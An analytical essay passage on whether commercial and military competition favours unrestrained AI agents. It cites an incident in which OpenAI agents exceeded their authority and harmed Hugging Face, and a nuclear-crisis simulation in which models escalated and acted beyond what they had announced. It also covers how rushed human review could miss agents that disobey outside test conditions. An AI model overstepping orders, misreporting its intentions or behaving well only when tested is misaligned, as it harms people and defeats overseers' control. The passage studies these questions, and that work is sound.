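Anthropic grew without, on balance, taking firms from OpenAI. Inc. Russia reports that 56.8% of firms paid for an AI service in October 2026. If all these percentages refer to the same group of firms, at least 28.6% of firms pay both developers, which is about half of those that pay for AI. Customers who use several suppliers can shift work gradually from one to another, so the number of paying firms may not reflect changes in how much each firm spends. The overlap also means that these firms aren't making a choice that eliminates one kind of agent.

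Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to its coding and office agents, Claude Code and Cowork. It also mentions the popularity Anthropic gained when the US Department of Defense labeled it a supply chain risk for blocking surveillance and drone uses. That refusal may therefore have won Anthropic some business, but nobody has measured how much. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause in the middle of this period, so its growth can't be evidence for keeping or dropping such pledges.

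OpenAI's customers didn't leave in large numbers after the Hugging Face incident. The company reported that its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter, when the incident became public. Meanwhile, Anthropic's token revenue from Ramp's customers fell 13% in September. Buyers may have judged that a failure in an internal test, under weaker safeguards than those on commercial products, had little to do with the agents they were using. That would limit how far customers can protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was among those harmed by the agents' behavior when most of OpenAI's customers weren't.

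Investors seemed to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, though not necessarily because of safety. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI, which had planned to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, struggled to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, and that difference alone could explain the preference.

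Anthropic's legal form is also relevant to whether plural values are a handicap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. The three have no fixed weights, so on paper the company resembles a pluralistic agent more than a profit maximizer. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year before, according to The Indian Express. The duty to balance clearly didn't prevent rapid growth. But it may not have required much sacrifice, because directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and in a fast-growing market the most profitable choice may often be the balanced one too.

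### Why the industry is weak evidence

Few developers make the decisions described here, and they have made only a handful of them. OpenAI prepared three successive versions of Astra for release, GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2, and held one back for overstepping its authority. This shows that a developer can reject a model for that reason, but three versions are too few to estimate how often developers will. If each version had the same independent chance of rejection, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1% to 91%.

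The decisions also had several causes. OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment, while it was preparing a model with more dangerous abilities and had fundraising ahead. Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected from governments, rivals and its own technology. Premise 4 of the argument from competition requires that nothing stronger opposes the advantage of single-minded agents. In these cases the caution of a few executives did oppose it, but that caution might not survive a change of management or a rival that was clearly pulling ahead. Both companies have said it would make sense to pace development, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to do most of this only if the whole industry does.

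Most of the numbers come from companies describing themselves. OpenAI invited the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR acknowledges that its investigators considered that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. Ramp's data cover only payments by its own customers, who are more likely than other firms to use digital tools, and leave out free services and personal subscriptions.

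Disclosure distorts the comparison between developers. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which it found by reviewing what its models had done. A developer that never did such a review would have nothing to report, and customers could easily conclude that its agents were safer.

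## The military version

Armed forces buy AI systems, as firms do, but the argument that competition will make military systems ruthless is based on competition in war rather than in sales. It has four steps.

1. In combat, the side that decides faster wins more engagements.
2. Human approval slows decisions, and rules about targets or methods exclude some winning moves.
3. States copy the weapons and methods that win.
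4. States that keep the restrictions lose territory, influence or independence to states that drop them.

If all four hold, the armed forces that remain will use AI systems that act quickly and without restraint, whatever their governments would have preferred.

The last two steps predate the debate about AI agents. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No authority protects states from one another, so states suffer if they defend themselves badly, and rivals imitate the military innovations of the most capable. In 2015 Allan Dafoe applied this idea to technology, arguing that military and economic competition pushes societies onto particular technological paths, though he allowed that human choices may matter more at smaller scales. Hendrycks applied the argument to AI agents, and expects countries that resist delegating decisions to them to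 fall behind.

### Whether faster decisions win

Speed decides some engagements. A missile defense crew may have only seconds to fire, and a person who must approve every shot will sometimes be too late. But automatic fire also makes mistakes faster, and the harm they do depends on what else is in the sky.

Suppose an air defense battery stops 95% of incoming missiles when it fires automatically and 80% when a person approves each shot. It hits one in 1,000 of the friendly aircraft it tracks in automatic mode and one in 20,000 with approval. The table gives the expected losses in a quiet week and in a heavy attack.

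| Situation | Missiles that get through: automatic | With approval | Friendly aircraft hit: automatic | With approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 4,000 friendly aircraft | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 200 missiles, 20 friendly aircraft | 10 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

In the quiet week, automatic fire stops 1.5 more missiles and hits about four friendly aircraft. In the attack, it stops 30 more missiles and hits almost no friendly aircraft. An army that switches between the two modes does better than one that always uses the same mode, so in this example competition favors a rule that depends on context.

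During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving the operators more control.

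The war in Ukraine provides evidence for and against such selection. Each army jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots. Some drones therefore carry software that steers them through the last stretch once a pilot has picked the target, so autonomy gives them a real advantage. But from 2024 Russian forces also used drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, and Ukrainian forces copied them. The cable limits a drone's range and movement but keeps a person in control until impact. Jamming selected for drones that work without a radio link, and greater autonomy was only one way to build them.

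Decision support, in which AI helps staff analyze intelligence or plan while people give the orders, is harder to judge. US forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Neither account measures whether Claude made the operations faster or more successful. Armed forces evidently found it useful enough to keep, but the first step requires a stronger claim.

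### What states copy

The third step assumes that armed forces can tell what wins. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives several reasons to doubt this in the American case. Planners underestimate how long projects will take and look for evidence that confirms their hopes. The US military has a "can-do" culture and tells its history partly as a series of victories through technology. The services compete for money, and program managers exaggerate what their projects can do in order to get it.

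This weakens the claim that autonomy will spread because it wins, but autonomy could still spread for other reasons. Officials who are too optimistic about autonomous systems may remove human approval even where it would have helped. Unrestricted systems would then become more common without any advantage in combat, much as Claude's rewriting made prompts longer in the arithmetic market even without selection.

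Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military effectiveness broadly and after a delay, partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. If AI follows this pattern, the state that gains most may be the one that uses AI widely in its factories, logistics and laboratories. It could do this without loosening the rules for its weapons.

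Step 4 depends on defeat, and Waltz observed that states die far less often than firms do. The speed of selection therefore varies greatly with what is competing. In the first section's example, single-minded agents needed 94 rounds to reach half the population. That would take less than four years if each round were a fortnightly software update for drones in an ongoing war, but more than nine centuries if each round were a war between major powers and one occurred every ten years.

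Wars will rarely eliminate the states that keep restrictions. Most of the pressure to drop them comes from fear of defeat, which leads governments to change their rules before a war. This can happen quickly, but it depends on what officials believe about their rivals. The pressure to adopt new technology also varies, and some political scientists argue that it depends on how power is distributed among states.

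### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers use simulations because nobody can run repeated wars to see which systems win. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, but developers have since replaced those models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

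Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a list of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through conventional attacks to full strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers that ranked them. In 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves, an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

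Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine had only a 40-turn limit. The nuclear figures in the table include the games against copies.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | With a deadline | All games | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
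|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats.

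GPT-5.2's results appear to support the fourth step. In games without a deadline, it signaled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents learned they could escalate safely. It lost every such game against another model, although Payne reports that it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents. The firm with a known limit on its output had the same problem in the duopoly.

But the scoring rule made this result likely. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities didn't count. If the game had scored victory as 1 and defeat as 0, and deducted 2 from both sides once anyone used a nuclear weapon, the winner would have finished with −1 in 20 of the 21 games, worse than a leader who surrendered on the first turn. The tournament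 shows that restraint loses when the rules reward escalation and barely penalize it. Real leaders have strong reasons to consider the harms that the game left out.

The least restrained model didn't do best either. Claude, which escalated steadily but never chose full nuclear war, had the best record. Gemini, the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, had the worst. (GPT-5.2 reached that level twice. The main text attributes both cases to accidents, though some footnotes describe them as choices.) These differences could easily be luck. If every game were a coin toss, a given model would win at least eight out of twelve about 19% of the time.

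The evidence on consistency is mixed. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72% to 75% of turns, while Gemini did so on only 50%. Claude kept its word 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, where nuclear use began, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents never adapted to this pattern. Honesty declined here much as it did in the Bidding Arena.

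No model gained copies by winning, so the tournament involved no selection. But Payne describes an earlier study he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma in evolutionary tournaments. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them in hostile environments. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Claude was more flexible. As in the models with visible dispositions, how well cooperation worked depended on who else was playing.

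### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Military buyers have publicly selected among AI systems at least once, when the US Department of Defense excluded Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes an appeals court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.

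On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic fought two cases, which had opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling lets the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not use the dispute to cut the company off from other agencies or from unrelated business with military contractors (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

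On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law in this case as not requiring a hostile motive. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

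Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On November 20 the court had still not decided, and the exclusion remained in force. Morse (2026) argued that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court's record made a rehearing likely. Also that day, Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms forbade using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, a broader list than the two prohibitions in the court's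 account.

### Selection by constraint

The Department of War rejected Anthropic as a supplier because of side constraints, whereas OpenAI held back a model whose constraints were too weak. The objection concerned the model as well as the company. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Every copy of a model inherits the constraints it learned in training, so a buyer who avoids them is selecting on a heritable trait.

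But the department didn't reject Claude for performing badly in combat. It kept using Claude in the Iran war after negotiations collapsed, which suggests that the model's usefulness outweighed its restrictions for a time. Judge Lin found that the designation in her case reflected a desire to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court instead tied the exclusion it reviewed to the refused contract term. On either account, officials excluded Claude without testing whether restricted systems fight worse.

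The effect on Anthropic is also uncertain. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has established that figure. But it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, so one very large customer could shut it out of one market without stopping its growth elsewhere.

The effect on other developers may be larger. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let the government use this power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer hoping for military contracts might then drop such restrictions in advance. In the Price equation, this would count as change within existing lineages rather than selection among them, but the constraint would still become rarer.

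Hegseth's demand covered "all lawful uses," so the law would still limit what the department did with Claude. It would have moved the decision about limits from the supplier to the customer. A buyer who insists on this wants an agent that obeys its commanders, and may have no use for one that ignores limits generally.

### What commanders need

Militaries depend on people following orders, and they need machines to do the same. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," though it didn't require a person to approve every shot. A weapon that couldn't complete an engagement as its commander intended had to stop or ask for further instructions.

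An agent that pursues its goal relentlessly would fail this requirement. A drone that went beyond its task, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, could restart a war during a ceasefire. The Pentagon complained that Claude might not do what commanders need during an operation, and that complaint would apply even more strongly to such an agent.

The risk of accidental escalation gives commanders another reason to want control. In 86% of the games in Payne's tournament, at least one accident made an action more extreme than the player had chosen. The opponent saw only the resulting action and couldn't tell that it was unintended. A system that exceeded its orders in a real crisis would create the same confusion, and its own side would suffer the response.

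One reply draws on Schelling's work on commitment. Payne cites research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This might give a state a reason to automate retaliation. But such a threat needs a simple mechanism that predictably does one thing, and an agent that could reconsider its goals would make the threat less credible.

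Agreements can protect restraint when neither side badly needs what they restrict. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agreements are weaker when a member feels threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, citing the danger from Russia. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since it explodes without anyone deciding to fire. These governments had accepted the ban for years and gave it up before any battle had shown that it put them at a disadvantage.

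A rule that requires human approval is also harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could remove the approval step overnight. If rivals can't see that a state has kept the rule, the state accepts a disadvantage without getting restraint from them in return. Allies are in a better position because they may train together and share systems, and they can refuse to share with a partner whose weapons hit friendly aircraft.

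### Obedience and goals of one's own

Military competition therefore seems to favor speed, obedience, predictability and fewer limits set by suppliers. A system with these traits could do terrible harm to the people it attacks without having any goals beyond its orders. Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it. If a state uses an obedient system to pursue conquest without restraint, the system provides the labor, but the unrestrained goals belong to the state.

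The traits can still become connected, because speed leaves fewer chances to notice when an agent stops obeying. Suppose a system recommends 10,000 targets a month. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 833 hours, the work of about five full-time officers. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in 56 hours. An army under pressure to act faster could choose the 20-second review and still report that a person approved every strike. That review would probably miss a system that had begun to exceed its orders slightly.

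Selection for obedience also favors agents that obey in the situations a buyer tests, even if they would disobey in others. In Payne's simulated crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. With a deadline, it used them in every game, though the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. A military buyer who tested the models only without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 the most restrained of the three.
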